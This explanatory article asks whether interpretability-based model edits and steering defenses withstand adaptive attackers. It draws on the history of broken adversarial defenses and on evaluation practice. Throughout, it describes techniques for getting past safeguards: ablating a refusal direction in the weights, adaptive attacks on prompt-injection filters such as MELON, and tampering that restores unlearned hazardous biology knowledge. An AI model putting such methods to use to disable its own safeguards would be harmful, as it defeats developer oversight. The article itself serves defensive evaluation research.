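# Do interpretability-based model edits give durable robustness against adaptive attackers?

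## What is an interpretability-based edit, and when does it count as durable?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes do things their developers do not want, such as giving dangerous instructions or obeying a command that a stranger has hidden in a web page. Developers usually respond by training the model further on examples of better answers. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. In an interpretability-based edit, researchers look there for whatever produces the unwanted behavior and change it, either in the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or in the numbers it computes while it runs. They hope that changing the source of the behavior will work in cases where training the outward behavior fails. It is harder to tell whether an edit will hold against an attacker who knows about it and tries to get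 around it. Judging that requires some understanding of what the edit changes and what the attacker can access.

### Activations, directions and components

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation. The activation that matters most here is the residual stream, a running vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work as a sum:

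stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information from one token to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately and often supplies stored facts. Both add their outputs to a shared vector, so researchers can examine what a single part contributed and remove it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates a model's components from its features. Components are the parts of the architecture that do the computing, for example attention heads (parallel units inside an attention module). A feature is a variable that researchers suppose the model uses, such as "this request is harmful". Researchers can find components on a diagram of the architecture, but they need evidence that the model uses a proposed feature.

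Many proposed features are directions, meaning vectors in activation space whose strength tracks, and may cause, some property or behavior. Single neurons seldom work as features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation to treat concepts as directions, but they list counterexamples, including features that curve or spread over several subspaces. They also warn that finding one direction that controls refusal does not rule out that the model represents refusal elsewhere too.

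### How researchers locate a mechanism

Localization is the search for the parts or directions that produce a behavior. Researchers do it by changing something and watching the output. The standard tool is activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes as taking three runs of the model. Typically, researchers first run a prompt that produces the behavior and save the activations. They then run a corrupted copy of the prompt, on which the behavior disappears. Finally, they run the corrupted copy again with one activation replaced by its saved value. If the behavior returns, that activation carries information the behavior depends on.

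Researchers can run two further checks: a part is necessary if the behavior fades when they disable it, and sufficient if the behavior survives when they disable everything else. Few findings pass both. A circuit, meaning a set of connected components that together produce a behavior, typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in that behavior, according to Barez and colleagues. That is a good scientific result, but the unexplained remainder is worrying for a defender because an attacker may be able to use it.

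Finding a direction takes less work. Researchers average the activations on prompts that show a behavior, average them on prompts that do not, and subtract one average from the other. Because a direction can accompany a behavior without controlling it, they then add or subtract the direction in the model's activations and check whether the behavior changes. While building a defense against commands hidden in retrieved text, Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, found two directions that separated attacks cleanly from other content but failed to steer the model.

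### Removing a direction, by hand

Take an activation with only two numbers, (3, 1), and a direction r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The dot product, 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, measures how strongly the direction is present. Multiplying r by 2.6 gives (1.56, 2.08), the part of the activation that lies along r. Subtract it:

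(3, 1) − (1.56, 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08)

The dot product of the result with r is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0, so the result has no component along r. In symbols, the edit is x′ = x − (r · x) r, which researchers call directional ablation.

The edit's effect on other directions depends on whether they overlap with r. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to r, so its dot product with the activation stays at 1.8. If the model also carries the behavior along that direction, the edit leaves that route intact. The direction (1, 0) overlaps with r, and its dot product with the activation falls from 3 to 1.44, so a harmless feature there would lose about half its strength. Both missed routes and damage to harmless features occur in real models.

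A steering defense often subtracts a fixed amount of a direction rather than the amount present. Subtracting 2r from (3, 1) leaves (1.8, −0.6), which still has a strength of 0.6 along r, and an input that raised the strength to 5 would keep 3. The defense therefore depends on how much it subtracts and how far an attacker can raise the strength.

The projection can also be built into the weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) applies it to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so the model can no longer write r there, and shows that this has the same effect as ablation at run time. The paper did this to switch refusal off, but defenders can use the same algebra. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that the two versions correspond to different threat models. A run-time edit is code around the model, which anyone with a copy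 of the weights can leave out, while a weight edit is included in every copy of the edited weights.

### Four kinds of defense

*Weight edits* change chosen parameters directly. ROME, a well-known example, rewrites a single fact. It uses patching to find the MLP layer that most affects the model's recall of the fact, then makes a small algebraic change to one matrix in that layer. Whether patching finds the right place to edit is disputed. Hase and colleagues argued in 2023 that localization is not useful for model editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) found that edits guided by this kind of patching often did no better than updating the whole model, though another way of locating facts did help. The projection worked out above doesn't depend on finding a particular place to edit. It needs a good direction, and it alters matrices throughout the model without identifying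 which ones matter.

In *training on internal states*, the developer specifies what the activations should look like and leaves training to adjust the weights until they do. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes Representation Noising (RepNoise) as pushing the activations for harmful examples toward random noise at each layer. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) begins in a similar way, then trains further so that the safeguard will survive later fine-tuning (additional training on new examples). Circuit breakers, a widely used defense, also belong here, although their name suggests that the method locates a circuit. All of these methods need examples of what to suppress, but not an explanation of how the model produces it.

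*Steering* adds or subtracts a direction while the model runs, without changing the weights. Russinovich subtracts one fixed vector, at a few layers, from every token of text returned by a tool. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) compares four steering methods: one steers every prompt, one steers only when the activations match a certain pattern, and two adjust the strength to the prompt. Making steering depend on the prompt spares harmless requests, but it also gives an attacker a second mechanism to defeat. Steering requires choosing a direction, layers and a strength, but not knowing which circuit reads the direction.

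*Removal of stored knowledge* aims to make a model lose certain facts. In practice it is also done through the weights, but it differs in its aim. How researchers choose where to edit can matter a great deal. Guo and colleagues studied how models recall which sport an athlete plays. One family of localization methods, including ROME's, selects the parts of the model with the largest effect on the final answer. Those parts tend to extract a fact already present in the activations and format it as a reply, so editing them can block the reply without removing the fact. The alternative is to find the MLP layers that look up the fact in the first place. For the sports data, Guo and colleagues did this with probes, simple classifiers that try to read the sport from the activations after each layer, and picked the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. Another method, PISCES, uses a sparse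 autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It finds the features tied to a concept and rewrites the MLP weights that produce them. Unlearning can also be done without locating the knowledge, for example by RepNoise-style training toward noise.

"Interpretability-based" covers edits that rest on a studied mechanism as well as those that rest on one broad direction or a set of examples. We learn little about what a precise edit could do from the failure of a broad one, and a good result for a broad direction is weak evidence that anyone has understood the mechanism.

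### Three attackers

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For internal edits, access to the model is the capability that most sharply distinguishes one case from another.

The weakest attacker can only send text, read the reply, revise, and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides this case by whether the attacker also sees the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token. Even an attacker who can only send text may have read the paper that describes the defense or practised on a similar model.

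A stronger attacker can also compute gradients through the defended model, including the edit. Gradients measure how a small change to the input would change any quantity inside the network, so the attacker can use them to guide the search instead of guessing. The attacker still submits only text. *SoK* (2026), a study of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), assumes a white-box attacker of this kind, who has full access to parameters and gradients but cannot fine-tune the model.

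The strongest attacker can change the model by retraining it, deleting parts of it or altering its activations as it runs. *TamperBench* (2026) calls all of these tampering. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do this. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) also includes models that leak and models whose owners sell fine-tuning as a service, which can let customers retrain a model within limits even when its weights are private. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) treats tampering as a problem only for open-weight models, which seems too narrow.

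Tampering attacks can recover much more unlearned knowledge than text attacks. Che and colleagues measured how well a model answered questions on hazardous biology after various kinds of unlearning. RepNoise, one of these methods, lowered the model's score from 0.70 to 0.29, not far above guessing. The best of five text attacks raised the score to only 0.30, while the best of six tampering attacks raised it to 0.65. Someone who tried only the text attacks might well have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

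### What durability means

An edit is durable under a given threat model if it still prevents the unwanted behavior after the attacker has learned how it works, put more effort into defeating it, and used all the access the threat model allows. Qi and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for safeguards that attackers cannot remove by modifying the weights, or can remove only with much greater difficulty. Their definition suits open-weight models, but edits to private models should also be tested against the attackers who can reach them.

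The requirement about the attacker's knowledge comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the system. Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep small secrets if they are easy to replace and an attacker cannot work them out by querying the system. A steering vector is a poor secret by this standard because it comes from the model's own behavior. The developer cannot just draw a new one at random, and anyone with the weights and the published method can fit a close approximation. Russinovich assumes that the attacker may know the exact vector.

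Researchers disagree more about how much effort to allow the attacker. Nasr and colleagues allow ample computing power because they don't consider a defense really secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary GPUs. Qi and colleagues accept more limited claims, which they compare to the rating of a household safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Such a rating is fine as long as it states the tools and the time. A claim of robustness is much harder to check when it doesn't specify the attacker or how much effort the attacker is allowed.

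Withstanding an attacker is different from working on ordinary inputs. A normal test averages results over a sample of prompts, so it can easily miss the worst case, which is what an attacker looks for. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1 percent chance of catching a failure, but an attacker who searches for one, with feedback after each attempt, isn't limited to those odds. Even a determined search can't cover every possible input, so Che and colleagues call its result a lower bound on the worst behavior, meaning the true worst case may be worse.

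A low attack success rate is also not enough by itself, because the edit must keep the model usable. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) observes that overwriting a model's weights with noise would make it very resistant to tampering but useless. A subtler problem is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Canesse and colleagues tested steering defenses on harmless prompts that shared wording or structure with a harmful one, and found severe losses even when scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

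Testing only against old attacks can even make the weaker of two defenses look better. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares a method that trains a model's activations to stay steady under attack with BCT, a related method that trains the model's outputs. On OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better against a fixed set of attacks. But when an attacker was trained specifically on each defended model, its attacks succeeded 57.4 percent of the time against BCT and 37.0 percent of the time against the activation method.

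## How were earlier adversarial defenses broken?

Researchers first met this problem in image classifiers, where a change to a photograph too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network label it wrongly. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Researchers proposed many defenses against such images, and other researchers broke most of them. Several of the defenses changed the network's internal computations, which makes them forerunners of today's internal edits. Attackers have had years to work on these earlier defenses.

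### How much the attacker may change

Without some limit on the change, the attacker's task would be trivial, because anyone can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The usual rule is that no pixel value may move by more than a small amount ε. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, then

max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

Researchers call this an ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the two images, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, or about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

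Attackers usually find adversarial examples with gradients. They nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the network's error, pull back any pixel that has moved past a set limit, and repeat. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) reports that even one step, moving each pixel by at most 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images from 89.8 to 56.4 percent. Most of the figures below are robust accuracy, the share of images a classifier still labels correctly under attack.

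### Attacks Meet Interpretability

The old defense that most resembles a modern internal edit is a detector for face-recognition systems, presented in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (AmI; Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018). Tao, Ma and colleagues guessed that a network recognizes an ordinary photograph by features people can see, such as eyes and noses, while an adversarial image acts through neurons that don't correspond to such features. If so, amplifying the neurons that do correspond to them should change the network's answer on an adversarial image but not on an ordinary photograph.

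Tao et al. (2018) looked for neurons tied to the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth in VGG-Face, a widely used face-recognition network. For the nose, they pasted other people's noses onto one face and listed the neurons that changed more than the median for their layer. Then they pasted the original nose onto other faces and listed the neurons that changed no more than the median. They kept only the neurons on both lists, which left fewer than 20 per attribute in any layer, although some layers have 4,096.

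The localization was respectable. A small classifier that used only the chosen neurons detected whether an image contained the attribute 93.5 to 99 percent accurately, compared with 83 to 95.5 percent on the same images for a classifier that used the network's whole face-descriptor layer.

Tao and colleagues then built a second version of the network that amplified the chosen neurons and weakened other strongly active ones. Their system ran both versions and rejected any input they classified differently. It caught an average of 94 percent of adversarial images across seven kinds of existing attack and wrongly rejected 9.91 percent of ordinary photographs. A rival detector caught 55 percent and wrongly rejected 23.32 percent. But none of the attacks had been designed to evade the comparison between the two versions.

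*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) showed that the AmI defense is not robust. Carlini's attack had white-box access to the original network and ignored the defense. It generated images that the original network misclassified with high confidence, repeating the process until AmI's modified version of the network made the same mistake. Every image eventually evaded detection, after a median of 25 attempts, while AmI wrongly flagged 9.9 percent of unmodified photographs. The attack also kept within a perturbation limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual limit. Carlini had to ask Tao and colleagues for that figure because their paper on AmI contains no threat model.

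The 94 percent and the 0 percent can be reconciled. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that the detector caught about 97 percent of them. That detection rate might slow down an attacker who had to submit each attempt to a live system that counts rejections, but it doesn't stop one who has a copy of the detector and can discard the failures in private.

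Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, came to the method's partial defense. Their case rests on a setting called β, which controls how strongly AmI amplifies the chosen neurons:

new value = 1.15v + (1 − e^(−x/β))v

Here v is the neuron's value and x is how far v is above the minimum, in standard deviations. A smaller β means a stronger edit. At x = 2, the formula multiplies v by 1.18 when β is 60 and by 1.48 when β is 5.

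Tao and colleagues reported a β of 60 for their detector. When Ma and colleagues ran the code at that value, the detector caught only 19 and 40 percent of images in two versions of one attack, compared with the published 97 and 98 percent. They could match the published figures only by choosing a different β, from 8 to 19, for each attack they tried. When they reran Carlini's attack, four images evaded the detector at β = 60, but it caught all four at β = 5. They also objected that Carlini had counted only images on which both networks made the same mistake, which excludes every image the detector would have caught.

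The objection about scope is fair about the wording, because Carlini's 0 percent is the rate after retries, not per attempt. It does little for the defense, since the attacker only needs the images that pass. The finding about β hurts AmI more than it helps, because a defender doesn't know which attack is coming and can't choose β to suit it. Ma and colleagues also reran an old attack at β = 5 without designing a new one for that setting, so their test was static.

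Figures in the later version of the reply, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025), settle most of the dispute. Ma and Ye ran 6,705 images made with Carlini's code through the detector at β = 5. The original network had labeled 5,385 of them correctly, and the detector flagged 4,948 of those, about 92 percent. These were failed attacks rather than clean photographs, but Ma and Ye count them as false positives. The detector rejected about 93 percent of all the images, so its rejection of the few that had fooled it before is unsurprising. The reply is still right that Carlini broke AmI at its published setting, which seems to be weaker than whatever settings produced AmI's published results.

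When Tao and colleagues left out the neurons for the nose, detection hardly changed on most attacks, though false alarms rose to 27.41 percent. This suggests that the interpretation contributed less to detection than they intended. The images from standard attacks may have been so fragile that almost any disturbance of the network would expose them, but an attacker can make sturdier ones.

### Obfuscated gradients

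A more common failure in those years was to disrupt the attacker's search for adversarial images without removing the images themselves. A gradient attack uses the slope of the network's error to find these images. If a defense makes the slope useless, the attack stalls even though the images still exist. As Carlini and colleagues write in their guide to evaluation, the failure of such an attack does not mean that the space of adversarial perturbations has shrunk.

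Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which defenses obscure the gradients that attackers use. A defense can include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It can add randomness, so that the gradient differs from one run to the next. Or it can chain together so many computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. They examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference, all said to withstand white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on one of these effects. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

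Dhillon and colleagues proposed a defense called stochastic activation pruning (SAP). Each time the network runs, SAP switches off a random selection of neurons in every layer, mostly weakly active ones, and scales up the rest. The idea of using randomness came from game theory, where a predictable player is often easy to exploit.

Suppose a layer has activations of 6, 3 and 1. SAP divides each by the total to get probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then draws neurons at random with those probabilities. The same neuron can be drawn more than once. With three draws, a neuron of probability p is drawn at least once with probability q = 1 − (1 − p)³, which gives 0.936, 0.657 and 0.271. SAP sets the neurons it never drew to zero and divides each of the others by its own q. The weakest neuron therefore becomes either 0 or 1 ÷ 0.271 = 3.69. Over many runs it averages 0.271 × 3.69 = 1, its original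 value.

This makes attacks harder because the gradient from one run is computed on a randomly thinned network, and the next run uses a different one. Dhillon and colleagues averaged the gradient over several runs in their own tests but relied mainly on single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues averaged over ten runs at every step of a longer search and reported that SAP's accuracy fell to 0 percent at the 0.031 limit.

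That result was wrong, but the correction gave SAP's users no reason to trust the defense. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020), written by the SAP paper's first author and one of the attackers, explains that the attackers had rebuilt the defense incorrectly. Real SAP averages the network's outputs over many runs. The attackers' version skipped this step, so they had to draw twice as many neurons to maintain its ordinary accuracy, which removed much of the randomness. The published attack mostly failed against the correct version. Even a very long search reached the chosen wrong label less than half the time.

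Dhillon and Carlini then noticed that images made to fool the network without SAP also fooled the SAP network 70 percent of the time. When an attack that ignores a defense beats one that has full access to it, the attack with full access is probably searching poorly. So they ran each image forward through SAP but took the gradient from the network without it, which reduced accuracy to 0.1 percent.

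The arithmetic above suggests why this worked. SAP rescales the activations it keeps so that every activation retains its original value on average, which preserves the network's accuracy. The rescaling also means that the plain network, which has a usable gradient, closely approximates the defended one.

For more than two years, the published verdict on SAP was correct but rested on a faulty test. Dhillon and Carlini say they found the mistake only because both teams had released their code. Athalye and colleagues list other symptoms of a masked gradient. Random guessing may find adversarial images that the gradient search misses, or raising the limit on changes to the image may fail to help the attacker. An attack with no limit should always succeed, since it could replace the whole image, so a success rate below 100 percent is another symptom.

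### Thirteen defenses that had faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, nearly every new defense came with an adaptive attack in its own evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all thirteen defenses they tested from leading conferences, using techniques already in the literature. Many of the original teams had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without redesigning it for their own.

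One of the thirteen defenses, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), was designed to destroy the gradient. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) proposed it in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, knowing that Athalye and colleagues had defeated defenses that only hid the gradient. Their network keeps the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, a layer with activations of 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00 passes on 5.00, 3.01 and 0. If a tiny change to the image turns the activations into 5.00, 3.00 and 3.01, the layer passes on 5.00, 0 and 3.01. A change of 0.01 has switched one neuron off and another on, so the next layer receives a very different input.

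With many such layers, almost any small change to the image makes the output jump, and the gradient doesn't exist at those jumps. Xiao and colleagues could think of no smooth approximation that an attacker could use instead. Even if one existed, they argued, its errors would accumulate across layers. They reported that a k-WTA network kept 13.1 percent accuracy under attack after ordinary training and 50.0 percent after adversarial training, which uses adversarial images as training data.

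Tramèr and colleagues plotted the network's error around an image and found short flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The slope at any single point was useless, but the average slope over a wider neighborhood still gave a useful direction for an attack. An attack that averaged the slope over many random nearby points reduced the two accuracies to 0 and 0.16 percent.

The drop from 50.0 to 0.16 percent is the more worrying of the two. Adversarial training alone would have kept a good part of that accuracy, so adding k-WTA made the network less robust. This is probably because adversarial training needs a strong attack to generate its training examples, and k-WTA severely weakened that attack. Athalye and colleagues had seen the same effect with a defense that recoded pixel values into coarse steps. Its designers reported 80 percent robust accuracy in combination with adversarial training,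 but a better attack cut that to 30 percent, well below what adversarial training achieved by itself.

Another of the thirteen defenses relied on much the same assumption as AmI. It added noise to each input and rejected the input if the network's scores shifted in an unusual way, on the theory that adversarial images are less stable than ordinary ones. Its designers reported a 71.4 percent detection rate. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0 percent by building adversarial images whose scores resembled those of an ordinary image from a different class, both with and without noise. An attacker with white-box access can directly target the values a detector uses, whether they are activations in the middle of a network or scores at the end.

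One defense, which trained a separate detector for each class on adversarial images, failed only partly, falling from a claimed 55 percent to 37 percent. Tramèr and colleagues had at first expected it to hold, and the only flaw in its evaluation was the choice of what the attack tried to maximize. They argue that none of the thirteen defenses had evidence to support its claims, not that the ideas behind them are worthless. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues ran similar tests on twelve language-model defenses, with similar results.

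### What lasted

Of the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined, the two that survived were both forms of adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average error on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small on the worst permitted version of each image:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of error(θ; x + δ, y) ]

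Here x is an image, y its correct label and δ the change the attacker makes. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack. In Madry and colleagues' version, the defender approximates this maximum with a gradient search against the current network, trains on the result, and searches again. The attacks therefore adapt to the network throughout training. Athalye and colleagues could not refute this method's claims, and measured 47 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 0.031 limit.

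Progress since then has been slow. The main public record is RobustBench, a leaderboard that runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on every entry. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust of the 98 models on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 track classifies 93.6 percent of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28 percent under attack at essentially the same limit. The attacker can still cause errors on a further 18 percent or so of images.

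The record holder, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), uses an internal edit. It adds a filter before each activation function in networks that have already gone through adversarial training. The filter replaces any value close to its usual average with the average itself. If the average is 1 and the filter covers a band of 0.2 on either side, 1.1 becomes 1 and 1.5 stays as it is. Amini and colleagues argue that small deviations carry little useful information but that attackers can exploit them. The filter raised robust accuracy from 73.71 to 75.28 percent, so about 1.6 points came from the edit and the rest from adversarial training.

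Those 1.6 points are also the least certain part. The filter's output is constant inside its band, so it passes back no gradient there, which can cause a standard attack to fail. Tramèr and colleagues found that AutoAttack only partly broke two defenses that their hand-designed attacks broke completely. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found that AutoAttack's gradient attacks can be ineffective when a defense masks gradients. An AutoAttack score alone therefore can't establish how much of the gain would remain under an attack designed for the filter.

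Robustness also lowers ordinary accuracy. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5 percent of images right, about six points more than the record holder. Across the leaderboard's 186 models and four tracks, Bunzel found that models trailed the best undefended model by an average of 7.7 to 29.5 points, depending on the track. Part of that gap comes from comparing older designs with newer ones. Compared with undefended networks of the same or similar design, the average gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points.

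More computing power may not close the remaining gap in robustness. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) calls robustness unsolved even on CIFAR-10 and cites earlier work that found scaling up adversarial training highly inefficient. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a projected ceiling on robustness near 90 percent, partly because some altered images also fool people.

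These figures hold only for the kind of change the defender trained against. Training on ℓ∞ changes gives limited protection under other measures of distance, as Athalye and colleagues noted. Attackers can also shift or rotate an image, or alter its hue while keeping its brightness, which the usual limits don't cover. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, describes a benchmark that tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each image, accuracy fell below random guessing.

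Certified defenses replace the attack with a proof. The best-known method, randomized smoothing, labels many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, no small change to the image can overturn it. Cohen and colleagues, who established the method, showed that when at least a share p of noisy copies get the winning label, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

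R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Future attacks can't break this guarantee, because it covers every change within that distance, including ones nobody has thought of. But the distance is short. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, 0.32 allows each to move by about 1.5 steps out of 255.

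Adversarial training and certification both depend on a sensible way to measure the size of a change. Changes to an image can be measured in pixel values, but text has no comparable measure, because replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a request. Some language model developers therefore use latent adversarial training, which searches for adversarial changes to the network's activations instead of its input text and limits the size of those changes.

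## What must a test do before it counts as evidence of robustness?

Most of the broken image defenses had passed their designers' own tests, which used attacks that were unlikely to succeed or were stopped too soon. Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guide to stop researchers from repeating these mistakes, and later work has applied its advice to language models. The best evidence a developer can usually offer is a serious but failed attempt to break the defense. The guide includes a long checklist, but Carlini and colleagues warn against following it mechanically. They expect some useless defenses to pass every item, and some of the strongest defenses at the time failed at least one.

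### Setting up the attack

A test starts from a threat model. Without one, it's unclear which experiments could refute a claim of robustness. Suppose a developer says that an edit stops a model from obeying commands hidden in web pages. A critic who downloads the weights and retrains the model hasn't refuted that claim, because the developer only promised protection against people who write web pages. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack outside the stated threat model may be important but doesn't break the defense. They also see no reason to test against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense, since surviving such an attack is the bare minimum.

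The tester then gives the attacker the details of the defense, including its code and, for a white-box claim, the edited weights. Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON shows how much these details can matter. MELON protects models that use tools, such as email, against prompt injection, meaning commands hidden in text the model reads. It runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarize, and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. An automated search with no information about MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search a full description, it soon produced text that affected the two runs differently, and its success rate rose to 95 percent.

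Once the tester knows how the defense works, they look for the assumption it depends on most. Tramèr and colleagues found that complicated defenses often rest on one or two parts, and that attacking only those parts can make an attack simpler and stronger. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defenses. For an internal edit, the assumption is usually easy to state. A defense that subtracts a direction relies on the attacks it must stop acting along that direction. A detector that reads activations relies on harmful inputs looking different from harmless ones inside the model.

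An automated attack works by raising a score, so the test also needs a score that always increases with the strength of the attack. Otherwise even a perfect search could reach the top score without defeating the model's defenses. For instance, if the score measures only how agreeable the start of a reply sounds, an attack can score very well against a model that goes on to refuse.

### Checking that the attack works

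If an attack fails against a defended model, the tester needs to know whether it would have worked without the defense. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a standard fixed attack from AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense installed. The attack succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time, so almost any defense added to that model would have looked excellent. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues found that the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini without a defense, while an adaptive search succeeded in 75 percent of cases.

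Carlini and colleagues advise testers to weaken a defense's settings and confirm that it becomes vulnerable. Internal edits allow a finer version of this check. With steering, the tester can set the strength to zero, confirm that the attack succeeds, and then raise the strength step by step. If the attack fails even at zero, the attack is faulty. A tester who invents a new attack should also try it on a defense that others have already broken.

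Comparing attacks can also expose mistakes, because an attack with more steps, access or freedom should do at least as well as a weaker one. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defense for AI agents, tried AutoDojo's adaptive attack on a DeepSeek model and found that the attack barely improved on the original fixed ones. The paper left the result out because the attack tested the defense so little. That was reasonable, but it leaves open how well the defense would hold up in that setting against an attack that works.

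### How much effort is enough?

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps in an attack and checking whether it succeeds more often. If it does, the tester should keep adding steps. They can think of few realistic attackers who could run 100 steps but not 1,000, and they cite a case that took a million.

AgentDojo's fixed attack, for example, never got past PIGuard, a filter that looks for hidden commands. AutoDojo's attack was revised over six rounds, using only information about which attempts had worked, and succeeded 28 percent of the time on GPT-4o-mini. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries, also gave the attack the filter's confidence scores, and reached a 71 percent success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two tests used different models, so the extra effort doesn't explain the whole gap between them.

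An attack can still succeed after its results level off. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model against Data Sentinel, another prompt-injection defense, its early attempts all scored badly. Partway through training, the model produced a few that partly worked, quickly improved on them and broke the defense. A tester who stopped early would have seen no progress. A plateau may only mean that one method has stalled, so the tester should restart it and try different methods.

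Testers should combine the results of different attacks prompt by prompt. Suppose that one attack breaks 20 of 100 harmful prompts and another breaks 30 different ones. The average success rate is 25 percent, and the better attack scores 30 percent. But an attacker can try both on every prompt:

20 + 30 = 50 prompts broken out of 100

If the second attack had also broken the 20 prompts the first attack broke, the total would have been only 30. Carlini and colleagues therefore count an example as broken if any attack breaks it, and they recommend using attacks that differ from one another.

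A score of zero also needs care. If each trial has a true success rate of p, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that would still produce such a clean result 5 percent of the time, set this equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If an attack fails in all 100 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 1,000 trials without a success would lower it to about 0.3 percent. These limits apply only to the attack that the tester ran, and a better attack may succeed much more often.

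Small rates matter because attackers can try again. If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A tester who made only 100 attempts against the same defense would see no successes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and would then give a perfect score to a defense that a patient attacker would almost certainly get through. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones rarely are. Near-copies of a bad prompt tend to fail together, while an adaptive attacker learns from failures and may need fewer tries. A live service may also suspend an account before it reaches 300 attempts. Even so, a success rate means little unless the tester says how many attempts it covers.

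Some evaluators now report an attacker's effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was less than $300 each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, and $24 in the area where Grok was weakest. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (a single method that works across many requests) below an estimated $14,000. That claim is limited to a stated cost, and others can test it.

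### Why did the attacks fail?

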